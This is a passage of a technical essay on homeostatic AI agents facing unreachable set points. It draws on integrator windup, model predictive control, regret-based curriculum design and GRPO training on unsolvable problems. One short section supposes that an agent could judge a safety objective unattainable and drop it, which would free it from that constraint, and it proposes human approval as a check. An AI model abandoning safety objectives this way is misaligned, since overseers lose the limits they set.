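Under leximin, an agent therefore doesn't spend effort on an objective it knows it cannot improve. An objective absorbs effort only if the agent can improve it slightly or wrongly believes it can. An agent that learns from experience is likely to hold such a belief, because no number of failed attempts proves that its effect is exactly zero.

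Suppose the agent believes there is a 1% chance that the second objective responds to effort as well as the first, and a 99% chance that it doesn't respond at all. The expected effectiveness of effort on the second objective is then 0.01. If the agent applies maximin to expected levels, it again spends 99% of its effort on something that is almost certainly useless. If it instead computes the minimum for each possibility and then averages, it spends 50% of its effort there. When the second objective doesn't respond, the minimum is 0 whatever the agent does, so its choice depends only on the unlikely case in which both objectives respond equally.

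### Wrong set points and outside interference

People can also make an objective unreachable by choosing a bad target. Pihlakas warns that an agent chasing an unachievable target on a misconfigured objective may damage others whose targets are correct. A small calculation shows how little it takes. An agent has two equally responsive objectives, and two units of effort, enough to bring both to their proper set point of 1. Someone enters 3 instead of 1 for the second. Under squared deviation, the agent minimizes

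$$(1-e_1)^2+(3-e_2)^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad e_1+e_2=2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the amounts of effort. The minimum is at $e_1=0$ and $e_2=2$. The agent completely neglects the first objective and pushes the second to twice its proper level, so the mistake harms both. With an entry of 2, the objectives end at 0.5 and 1.5. Squared deviation is therefore robust to a stubborn objective but sensitive to an exaggerated target. The logarithm has no set point to get wrong, though it also gives the agent no reason to stop at the proper level.

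Pihlakas also worries that an outsider could exploit a homeostatic agent by pushing one of its variables far out of range. Such interference could turn a responsive objective into a stubborn one. If the outsider undoes 99 of every 100 units of progress, the agent in effect faces an objective with an effectiveness of 0.01. An agent using maximin would then spend 99% of its effort repairing the damage. An agent using squared deviation would spend about 1%, which protects its other objectives but lets the outsider keep this variable out of range.

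### Integrator windup

Control engineers have dealt with unreachable targets for much longer than AI researchers. The simplest case is the proportional-integral controller, which adjusts an input such as heating power according to the current error and the sum of past errors. Rawlings (2022), in *Tracking, disturbances and zero offset*, writes it as

$$u(t)=k_c\Big(e(t)+\frac{1}{\tau_I}\int_0^t e(t')\,dt'\Big)$$

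Here $u$ is the input, $e$ is the set point minus the measured value, and $k_c$ and $\tau_I$ are constants that the engineer chooses. The integral is meant to remove small lasting errors. But if the error settles at a nonzero value, the integral keeps growing and the controller's output grows with it, which engineers call windup.

Suppose a greenhouse has a set point of 20 °C, but on a cold night its heaters can only hold it at 15 °C. Over ten hours, the controller's integral term, which accumulates the error, grows by 50 degree-hours. This makes no difference at first because the heaters are already at full power. In the morning the sun warms the greenhouse past 20 °C, but the controller may keep heating because of the accumulated error. It would take ten hours at 25 °C to cancel the 50 degree-hours.

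Windup and the negative utility monster have the same cause, an error that can't reach zero, but they do harm at different times. The heating controller does most of its damage after the target becomes reachable again. An agent with several objectives does worse immediately, because effort spent on the unreachable one isn't available for the others. An agent that also kept a running total of unmet needs would have both problems.

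Standard remedies stop the integral from growing while the input is at its limit, or pull it back according to the gap between the demanded and the actual input. Another remedy is to let old errors fade. If the sum fades by 1% per step, it can never exceed a hundred times a constant error, but the controller no longer removes small lasting errors completely. Rawlings describes accumulating the error in the controller's predictions instead of the distance from the set point. A controller that predicts 20 °C and measures 15 °C adjusts its estimate of how much heat the greenhouse is losing. Once it correctly predicts 15 °C, the accumulation stops, even though the greenhouse is still too cold.

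### Planning for the nearest reachable target

That last option is used in model predictive control, where the controller uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. Before planning, it can solve a separate problem to find which of the steady states the system can maintain is closest to the desired values. It then steers towards that state.

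A set point can be out of reach even for a very powerful controller. Rawlings notes that a controller can hold no more variables at freely chosen set points than it has inputs to adjust. In his example, the controller of a chemical reactor can change the coolant temperature and the outflow. It measures the concentration, the temperature and the liquid level, but only the concentration and the level have set points. If the designer also gave the temperature a set point, the three would generally be incompatible. Likewise, an AI agent with fifty set points and ten independent ways of affecting the world generally cannot reach all fifty at once, however hard it tries.

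Replacing an unreachable set point with a reachable one discards information about which direction would have been better. In *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (2008), Rawlings and four colleagues therefore keep the original set point in the controller's objective. The system still settles at the best steady state it can maintain, but it approaches that state quickly when this brings it closer to the original set point and slowly when this takes it further away.

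Amrit (2008), in *Economic optimization in Model Predictive Control*, gives an example with numbers. A system has a state $x$ and an input $u$, and at each step

$$x_{k+1}=0.3\,x_k+u_k$$

$$\text{profit}=-3x_k^2-5u_k^2-2x_ku_k+98x_k+80u_k$$

Profit is highest, at about 920, when the state is 14.6 and the input is 5.1. But holding the state at 14.6 takes an input of 10.3, so the system can't stay at this point. The most profitable point it can maintain is a state of 11.2 with an input of 7.9, for a profit of about 866. Since profit is quadratic, the shortfall from the maximum is equivalent to a squared penalty for distance from an unreachable set point.

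Amrit compared a controller that tracks the best steady state with one that maximizes profit directly. Over the simulated run, the tracking controller lost $642.60 relative to the maximum, and the profit-maximizing controller lost $588.20, or 8.5% less. Both totals include the unavoidable loss of about $55 per step at the steady state. In a second test, in which a disturbance shifted the best steady state, the losses were $102.59 and $48.72, respectively. The tracking controller loses more because it moves quickly to its target even when the system is temporarily in a more profitable state.

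Keeping the unreachable set point causes a problem like the logarithm of zero. If an objective stays 0.3 short forever, its squared penalty is 0.09 per step, and the total over an endless future is infinite. Rawlings (2011) points out in *Optimizing Process Economic Performance with Model Based Control* that every possible plan has an infinite total, so the total can't rank them. The usual stability proofs also fail because the planned penalty doesn't fall steadily over time. The 2008 paper avoids the infinite total by planning over a limited period and requiring each plan to end at the best steady state. Proving that the system settles there required a new method, and the result assumes that the model is accurate.

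That assumption matters more when the target is out of reach. A controller with a wrong model can still hit a reachable target by pushing until the measured error is zero. When the target is unreachable, the error never gets to zero, and the best compromise depends on how much each input really changes each variable. In *Adaptive steady-state target optimization using iterative modified gradient-based methods*, Shead, Muske and Rossiter show that a controller with a wrong model can settle at a compromise that isn't the closest one available. They estimate the true effects from past settings, but the controller sometimes has to disturb the system on purpose to learn them. In *Conditions for which MPC fails to converge to the correct target*, they also warn that standard ways of choosing a target may fail when limits keep the system from reaching the desired state.

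Engineers sometimes make a set point unreachable on purpose. Willersrud, Imsland and colleagues studied an offshore oil and gas facility where the controller is given a production target it can't meet so that it produces as much oil as possible. An AI agent that can't reach its set point would likewise behave like a maximizer, which weakens one of the arguments for set points, that they give an agent a place to stop. A designer can't tell from the formula alone whether an agent will behave this way, and also needs to know what the agent is capable of. An agent that can reach its set point could also become a maximizer later, without any change to its goals, if its abilities declined or its environment became harsher.

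### Giving up constraints in order

Controllers also have constraints that they should never violate, and sometimes no plan satisfies all of them. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) explains that disturbances or model errors can cause this from one moment to the next. A controller with only strict constraints would then have no plan, so engineers have to decide in advance which constraints it may relax.

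Afonso and Galvão, in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, separate physical limits, such as a valve that can't open beyond 100%, from operating limits set by the plant's operator. Only the operating limits can be relaxed. The controller can either minimize the time it spends outside them or add a penalty for each violation to its objective. In their simulation, an object started at position 1.5, outside its limits of −0.5 and 0.5. Minimizing the time brought the system back within its limits sooner, but can allow larger violations along the way. A small penalty made the controller behave almost as if the limits didn't exist. According to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, a very large penalty can make the system respond badly, so the paper proposes checking whether the limits are compatible before planning.

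Other controllers follow a ranking. In *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001) report that several commercial controllers drop the lowest-ranked constraints when they can't satisfy them all. Their own method keeps every constraint and computes the smallest necessary violations, starting with the highest-ranked constraints. They tested it on a simulated refinery column, ranking constraints on gasoline quality above those on diesel quality because they assumed gasoline is worth more.

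This is triage with a human-made list, and it gives an answer within the 30 seconds between measurements. But a strict ranking can bring the sink back. In an example from Vada and colleagues, the controller compares two sets of violations, (0.10, 0.01, 10000) and (0.10, 0.011, 0). It ranks the first set as better because the second violation is smaller by 0.001, even though the third is 10,000 instead of 0. A hard-to-satisfy constraint near the top of the list could therefore worsen the other violations as much as it would under leximin. Pihlakas has the same concern about strict priorities in AI agents. He writes in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that designers must either keep high-ranked objectives from causing extreme losses in lower-ranked ones, or give a high rank to every objective where an extreme loss is unacceptable.

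### Lower targets and caps on effort

The engineering practice suggests giving an AI agent a reachable target too. If the patient's comfort can't rise above 0.4 for long, setting the target at 0.4 removes the deficit, but a set point also penalizes excess. If comfort rises to 0.6 on a good day, an agent with squared penalties would have a reason to bring it back down. Amrit's tracking controller does a milder version of this. Without that penalty, the agent would still have no reason to prolong the good day. It would be better to keep the original target and compare options by how much they improve on the best maintainable level, though an agent using maximin would still put far too much effort into small improvements.

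A cap on effort limits the damage even when no one knows what is reachable. If the maximin agent in the first example could spend at most 20% of its effort on the stubborn objective, it would bring the responsive objective to 0.8 instead of 0.01. The stubborn objective would end at 0.002 instead of 0.0099, a small loss by comparison.

A cap on the share of effort that any objective can receive slows the response to emergencies that the agent could resolve. A fire that takes an hour to put out with full effort would take five hours at 20%, even if it didn't spread. A designer could allow full effort for a limited time and apply the cap only if the objective hasn't improved, which would make the cap work much like a rule for giving up.

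### When to give up

A rule for giving up can make two mistakes, abandoning an objective that would have recovered and persisting with one that is hopeless. Suppose again that the agent has one unit of effort and two objectives at 0. The first responds fully. The second either responds equally well or not at all. The agent can divide its effort evenly, or abandon the second objective and put everything into the first. The cost of a mistake is the difference in score between the two choices:

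| Scoring rule | Cost of abandoning a recoverable objective | Cost of persisting with a hopeless one | Chance of recovery below which the agent should give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0.5 | any chance short of certainty |
| Squared deviation | 0.5 | 0.25 | one third |
| Maximin | 0.5 | 0 | never |

Under maximin, persisting with a hopeless objective doesn't lower the score, because that objective keeps the minimum at 0 whether or not the agent persists. The score leaves out any loss to the other objective. An agent that uses its own maximin score to decide when to give up will therefore persist as long as it estimates any chance of success. Leximin fixes this only when the chance is exactly zero. The decision to abandon an objective has to use some other measure of the losses from persisting, and someone has to choose that measure.

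The agent also needs evidence that an objective is lost before abandoning it. Suppose it starts with a 50% belief that the objective is recoverable, and each attempt on a recoverable objective succeeds 10% of the time. After seven failures, the belief falls below one third. If wrongly giving up is 99 times as bad as wrongly persisting, the agent should continue until the belief is below 1%, which takes 44 failures. If each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, reaching the same two levels of belief takes 69 and 458 failures. The harder an objective is to restore, the more failures the agent needs to see before treating it as lost.

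An agent that stops pursuing an objective also stops learning whether it can be achieved. If a new treatment makes the patient's pain curable, an agent that gave up last year won't find out unless it tests again. The refinery controller avoids this by recomputing its violations every 30 seconds, so it returns to a constraint as soon as the constraint becomes achievable. An AI agent could reserve 1% of its effort for occasional new attempts. That seems like little effort for being able to reverse a decision to give up, although it doesn't help with objectives that decay beyond repair while the agent neglects them.

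### Who decides that an objective is lost

In the refinery, people choose the ranking beforehand and the controller only applies it. This works because engineers know the plant and can list its constraints. An agent in a less predictable setting will face conflicts that the ranking doesn't cover.

Letting the agent decide by itself whether an objective is attainable is risky if some of its objectives are about safety. If a safety objective limits how well the agent does on everything else, the agent could do better on the rest by concluding that the safety objective is unattainable. A slightly pessimistic estimate of how well safety measures work would be enough to produce that conclusion without any deception, and after giving up the agent would collect little evidence against the estimate.

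Requiring a person to approve each abandonment would guard against this, and such decisions should be rare, unlike the frequent vetoes of the bottle-carrying agent. The person would still depend largely on the agent's own estimates of what is achievable, and the agent would need a default while it waits for an answer. A cap on effort is a sensible default because the agent then wastes little on a hopeless objective and doesn't abandon an achievable one.

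Whoever decides should also distinguish between an objective that can't improve and one that can't get worse. One of Pihlakas's example objectives concerns harm to people and has a set point of zero. If the agent counts every person it has ever harmed, a single accident puts this set point permanently out of reach. Under squared deviation, the first harm adds a penalty of 1 and the second adds 3, so the agent has more reason to be careful after an accident than before. If someone deletes the objective because the agent can no longer satisfy it, the second harm adds no penalty. An agent should therefore stop trying to restore a lost objective but keep the full penalty for making it worse.

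## Training on the hardest mazes when some have no exit

The greenhouse controller had one set point it couldn't reach. A program that builds practice levels for a learning agent can create thousands of levels the agent can't solve if it always looks for the level with the lowest reward. Each level then acts as a separate objective, and the training follows maximin because all the practice goes to the level where the agent does worst.

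*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this kind of training unsupervised environment design. A developer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a second program, the generator, fills them in. The simplest generator places everything at random, but random blocks seldom form anything like a maze. If the generator instead minimizes the agent's reward, the surest way to do so is to wall off the goal. The agent then gets nothing whatever it does, so it can't learn which moves are better.

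### The maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues tested this on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge. The generator places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks on the 169 free tiles. The agent sees only a window of 5 by 5 tiles. If it reaches the goal at step $M$ out of a maximum of $T$, its reward is

$$R=1-0.9\,\frac{M}{T}$$

and otherwise it gets zero.

"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" compared three ways to generate training mazes: at random, with a generator that minimizes the agent's reward, and with PAIRED, the method it introduced. Each method trained five agents, and every agent got ten attempts at human-designed mazes it had never seen. The table shows the success rates on the two hardest mazes.

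| Test maze | Random levels | Lowest-reward generator | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from 50 attempts by only five agents, so the difference between 0% and 10% may be chance. During training, agents given levels by the lowest-reward generator also didn't clearly learn to solve longer mazes than agents given random levels. Using several generators and several agents at once didn't help.

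The same thing happened to a simulated hopping robot whose opponent could twist its joints. Dennis and colleagues first limited the opponent to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. From then on, the reward-minimizing opponent kept the robot's reward at zero until training ended.

### Scoring levels by regret

PAIRED replaces the agent's reward with its regret, the gap between the best achievable result on a level and the agent's own:

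$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the average reward of the agent's policy $\pi$ on it, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. On an unsolvable maze both terms are zero, so the regret is too.

An agent might face three mazes, each with a limit of 250 steps. In the easy maze, the goal is 10 steps away, and the agent always reaches it but takes 20 steps. In the hard maze, the goal is 50 steps away, and the agent finds the shortest path in one attempt out of ten and otherwise fails. The third maze has no route to the goal.

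| Maze | Best achievable reward | Agent's average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.036 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.820 | 0.082 | 0.738 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimizes the agent's reward picks the unsolvable maze, and keeps picking it because practice there changes nothing. One that maximizes regret picks the hard maze first. Once the agent always solves that maze in 50 steps, its regret there is zero, and the generator switches to the easy maze, where the agent still wastes ten steps.

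Regret also puts hard levels in a sensible order. If the agent can solve neither a maze with a 50-step path nor one with a 150-step path, its regret is 0.82 on the first and 0.46 on the second. The generator therefore starts with the easier maze. Dennis and colleagues point out that any bonus for speed has this effect.

Nobody knows the best achievable reward on every level, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents play each new level several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best result minus the first agent's average. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the first agent learns to reduce it. A level that neither agent can solve scores zero, even if it has a solution.

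The method therefore depends on a good start. Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that went through the grid tile by tile and could place as many blocks as there were tiles. Agents trained with it could solve mazes with paths of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the main experiment's generator. The researchers suspect that the untrained generator produced mostly impossible mazes, on which every regret estimate was zero, so it had no signal to learn from.

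Regret can also correct the choice between finished policies. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, and policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin chooses A, because its worst result is 0. The largest regret is 100 for A and 1 for B, so minimax regret, the rule that minimizes the largest regret, chooses B. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes and among failures.

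### Regret that no policy can remove

Often no such policy exists, because the agent can't see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze whose goal is hidden at the end of either the left or the right arm. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. Each version has a policy that earns 1, but since the agent can't tell the versions apart, it does best to toss a coin, which leaves an average regret of 1 in both. If it always turned left, its regret would be 2 whenever the goal was on the right.

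In an illustration by Beukman and colleagues, the reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so regret there can't exceed 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret therefore eventually produces only T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. By then the agent already satisfies minimax regret, even if it can't find its way through an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. An objective that is hard to improve absorbs effort in a similar way under maximin, except that the T-maze has a good solution that the agent lacks the information to choose.

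In a small game from their experiments, there are six levels in three pairs, and the agent can't distinguish the two levels of a pair. In the pair with the highest stakes, the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, so a regret of 1 is unavoidable. In another pair, action A earns −0.1 and B earns 0.1 on the first level, while A earns 0.7 and B earns −0.7 on the second. Choosing A with a probability of 87.5% would reduce the regret to 0.175 on both levels. But any policy with a regret of up to 1 on this pair still satisfies minimax regret, because the first pair already sets the maximum. In the simulations, the generator soon stopped using the other pairs, and the agent never reached the best possible result on them.

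Higher stakes make the problem worse. In another experiment, an agent must pull the correct lever out of 64. It wins or loses 1 if it can see the answer, and 10 if it can't. Guessing when the answer is hidden scores −9.7 on average, a regret of 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2, even if the agent always pulls the wrong lever. Agents trained on maximum regret practised almost only on hidden answers and failed to learn to pull the lever they had been shown.

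Simulated robots did as badly. Beukman and colleagues mixed a walking task with levels in which a robot won or lost 10,000 points on a guess. A four-legged robot trained on high-regret levels scored −50 at walking, about the same as one trained on levels with the lowest reward (−49). Three other robot bodies gave similar results. The damage was smaller in a maze task where the generator could blindfold the agent. Almost all the training runs were then blindfolded, but the agent still solved many ordinary test mazes.

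### Solving the remaining levels in turn

Beukman and colleagues' refinement first trains the agent to minimize its largest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels used so far, removes those levels, and minimizes the largest regret on the rest. It repeats this until no levels remain. The agent keeps its original guarantee, and its worst regret on the remaining levels can only fall or stay the same.

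The procedure resembles leximin but is weaker, because the fixed behaviour may be a poor choice for some later level that looks the same to the agent. Beukman and colleagues leave a true leximin version to future work.

They also show why an agent can't simply recompute minimax regret as it learns more about its situation. Suppose it gets a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time and must then bet $100 on which level it is in. If it plans to follow the signal, its regret is $2 on either level. If it instead applies minimax regret after seeing the signal, it tosses a coin, because both levels are still possible and the rule ignores how probable each one is. Its regret is then $100.

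With the refinement, the four-legged robot scored 257 at walking, and the agent with the levers always pulled the correct one when it could see the answer. However, the method requires knowing which observations can occur on which levels. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their test environments, but they doubt it would be practical elsewhere. They also trained only one policy and used at most four rounds, though the theory may require as many rounds as there are levels.

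They designed these experiments to produce irreducible regret, which no policy can remove, and acknowledge that it had seldom caused trouble in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that most researchers measured regret too inaccurately for their generators to consistently find levels with irreducible regret.

### What the usual estimates measure

By 2024, many researchers had replaced the trained generator with a simpler method that creates random levels and keeps those with high estimated regret. (*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later brought PAIRED to a comparable standard.) One common estimate, Maximum Monte Carlo, takes the agent's best result so far on a level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts its own prediction of its reward, $V$, averaged over the steps of an attempt:

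$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. Another, positive value loss, averages how far results exceed the agent's predictions and ignores results that fall short.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both in a simulated robot navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated only slightly with the agent's success rate. Positive value loss was somewhat better but so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Much of the training therefore went to levels that were too easy. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor predictions by the agent, which sees too little of its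 surroundings to judge how well it is doing.

They propose to score a level by its "learnability",

$$p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. The score is zero for levels it never or always solves and highest at a success rate of 50%. By default, the method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. It then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels, and repeats the selection after every 50 updates.

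Rutherford and colleagues tested agents on 10,000 random solvable levels and looked at the levels where each agent did worst. In single-robot navigation, all methods had similar success rates over the full set, but agents trained on learnable levels did better on their worst levels. The only other method that matched them scored levels by $1-p$, which is close to true regret, and drew them from a set containing only solvable levels. The same score did poorly when the set included unsolvable levels, because $1-p$ is highest for levels that can't be solved. Regret therefore worked as the theory predicts, but only with information about solvability that a designer usually lacks.

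Learnability doesn't fully solve the problem of the T-maze either. An agent that turns left or right at random succeeds 50% of the time, which gives the maze the highest possible score, 0.25. If the agent settles on always turning left, the score drops to zero in both versions, so the maze won't necessarily take up training time forever. Learnability protects much better against guesses that rarely succeed, since guessing among 64 hidden levers scores only 0.015.

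### Levels that need a key

More recent work has split between the two approaches. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, while *TRACED* (2025) tries to improve the estimate of regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also tries to improve that estimate, and reports a case where learnability does badly.

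Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. In a few, the door blocks the only route, so the agent needs a skill that it can't practise in the other mazes. Selecting training levels by learnability gave poor results on test mazes where the agent had to unlock the door, and selecting them by either of the older regret estimates gave worse ones. They suggest that the success rate alone contains too little information, because it doesn't reflect anything that happens before the end of an attempt.

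Mead and colleagues' own estimate of regret is the gap between the agent's highest prediction of its outcome during an attempt and the actual outcome. If the predictions were accurate and the environment had no randomness, this gap could never exceed the true regret. But predictions can be too optimistic, and an unsolvable maze would then get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

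This estimate worked better than the older ones in every method tested. The best results came from combining it with a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it, though training took about four times as long. The advantage grew in larger mazes, where random generation seldom produces a level that needs the key.

The least satisfactory part of the method is that it gives unsolved levels a score of zero, which treats a maze the agent hasn't solved yet as if it had no exit. If the agent has never used a key, the mazes that would teach it to use one also score zero. Learnability has the same limitation, and so does PAIRED when the antagonist also fails.

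### Maths problems that a language model never solves

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train a model on problems with checkable answers. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage,

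$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the answer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

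GRPO thus ignores unsolvable problems without anyone identifying them. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that, for very large groups, the average size of the advantage is greatest for problems the model solves half the time. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sigma$ and each incorrect answer has an advantage of $-p/\sigma$. Since $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the average size is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, twice the square root of learnability.

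| Success rate *p* | Failure rate, 1 − *p* | Learnability | Average size of the GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The square root gives hard problems relatively more weight than learnability does. But real groups are small, and with eight answers and a success rate of 1%, all eight are wrong 92% of the time. A checker that randomly accepted half of all answers would also give a problem the strongest signal, although the model could learn nothing from it, much as in the T-maze.

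Choosing training problems of suitable difficulty can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), a model trained to write code in a less common programming language solved 52.2% of test problems after practising on random problems and 68.6% after practising on ones selected by difficulty. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems for which it produced no correct answer. This correlation is weaker evidence, because a worse model will also fail more problems.

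Several studies have asked whether such problems are really unsolvable. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem unsolvable if a model fails it 64 times in a row. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in this way, and most of those problems contributed nothing throughout training. But a model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has a 53% chance of failing it 64 times in a row. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore treats a run of failures only as a sign that success is rare.

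Guidance from a teacher let the model in *Unlocking the Unsolvable* learn from problems that had given it no signal before. Partial credit can also help. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training failed on some programming tasks when only a fully correct program earned a reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed let the model learn, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The partial reward worked better as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward.

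Such remedies are not reliable. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested methods designed for this situation, including rewards for good intermediate steps, and all failed on a simple graph-search task. The paper also discusses adding easier versions of the task, from which a model can learn actions that carry over to the hard one. This requires knowing what an easier version looks like, just as guidance requires a teacher who can make progress on the problem. A developer who has neither can judge only by the number of failures.

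## Homeostatic agents close to all their set points

When all of a homeostatic agent's variables are close to their set points, hardly any action can improve its score. Its behavior then depends on the shape of its penalties. If the penalty is nearly flat around the set point, a slight incentive from elsewhere can pull the agent off target, while a steep penalty makes it correct disturbances too small to matter.

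### Exponents in the drive model

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, where reward is a reduction in drive, the drive for a single variable with deviation $d$ simplifies to

$$D=d^{\,n/m}\qquad\text{with slope}\qquad \frac{n}{m}\,d^{\,n/m-1}$$

If $n$ is larger than $m$, the slope falls to zero as the deviation does, and the agent becomes nearly indifferent to deviations close to the set point. If $n=m$, the slope is 1 at every distance. If $n$ is smaller than $m$, the slope grows without limit near the set point, so the agent cares most about the last correction.

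Keramati and Gutkin choose $n>m>1$ because the model then reproduces several habits of real animals, including an aversion to risk. In one simulation, an agent chose between two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, one less reliably than the other. It learned to prefer the more reliable one, because frequent small deviations carried a smaller total penalty than rare large ones. The same choice of exponents produces both the indifference near the set point and the caution about large deviations, so a designer can't get the caution without some of the indifference.

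With several variables, the root in the formula complicates this because it makes each variable's slope depend on the other deviations. For $n=m=2$, if energy is 0.3 off target and water is 0.01 off, the slope for water is only 0.03. If both are 0.01 off, each has a slope of 0.71, compared with 0.02 under a plain sum of squares. So with equal exponents, the agent neglects a small deviation only while it has a larger one. This matters once the agent can trade its drive against some other reward.

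Agents that learn by trial and error also don't settle at the set point. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units away and could move one unit up or down at a time. The average level converged on the set point, but individual agents kept wandering around it, and the spread between them became constant. Some of this wandering is exploration, so it doesn't cleanly measure indifference.

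### The standing error

Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a set temperature and saves electricity when it lets the temperature drift. It earns an outside reward $r$ for each unit of deviation $s$ and pays a squared penalty with weight $w$, so its score is

$$r\,s-w\,s^2$$

The score is highest where its slope, $r-2ws$, is zero, which gives

$$s=\frac{r}{2w}$$

With $r=1$ and $w=10$, the agent settles 0.05 off target, where it gains 0.05 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.025. Because the penalty has no slope at the set point, any outside reward above zero keeps the agent somewhat off target.

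A heavier weight shrinks the error without removing it. At $w=1000$, the error falls to 0.0005, but then a large deviation in this one variable outweighs nearly everything else the agent is supposed to do. An integral term like the greenhouse controller's would remove the error, but it would also expose the agent to windup.

Keramati and Gutkin derive the same result for overeating. They assume that very tasty food brings an extra reward $T$ that has nothing to do with hunger. For a squared drive and a meal that raises the internal level by $K$, the reward is

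$$(H-H^*)^2-(H+K-H^*)^2+T$$

where $H$ is the current level and $H^*$ the set point. Multiplying this out shows that the animal behaves exactly as if it had no extra reward and a set point of

$$H^*+\frac{T}{2K}$$

The shift equals $r/(2w)$ for a weight of 1 and an outside reward of $T/K$ per unit eaten. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units short returned to the set point on ordinary food but settled above it on tasty food with the same nutritional content. More nutrition per meal makes the shift smaller, because the agent collects the extra reward less often on the way up.

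The error can be much larger if the outside reward arrives at every step and the designer rewards only reductions in drive. An agent with a discount factor $\gamma$ counts a reward one step later as worth only $\gamma$ times as much. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for such an agent, maximizing the reduction in drive amounts to minimizing the drive over time. The algebra behind their proof, extended to an endless run, is

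$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes no difference if drive is all the agent cares about. Against an outside reward that it collects at every step, however, it reduces the effective weight of the penalty, and the standing error becomes

$$s=\frac{r}{2w\,(1-\gamma)}$$

For $r=1$, $w=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent stays 0.5 off target instead of 0.05. It receives a penalty for a deviation only once, when it leaves the set point, but it keeps receiving the outside reward. At $\gamma=1$ the error has no limit. A designer can avoid this by penalizing the agent's current deviation at every step.

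### Many small deviations

Under a squared penalty, a hundred deviations of 0.05 count as much as one of 0.5, because $100\times0.05^2=0.5^2=0.25$, even though their sum is ten times as large. This weighting is reasonable within a single body, where a hundred slight chills are less dangerous than one severe case of hypothermia. The case for it is much weaker if each deviation is a small harm to a different person.

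Suppose the agent from the example looks after a hundred rooms and saves electricity in all of them. It lets each room drift by 0.05, gains 5 in total and loses 2.5. Each tenant is only slightly affected, and no single objective looks bad enough for the agent to act on it. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* warns of a related error, splitting one large group-level discrepancy into many small individual ones.

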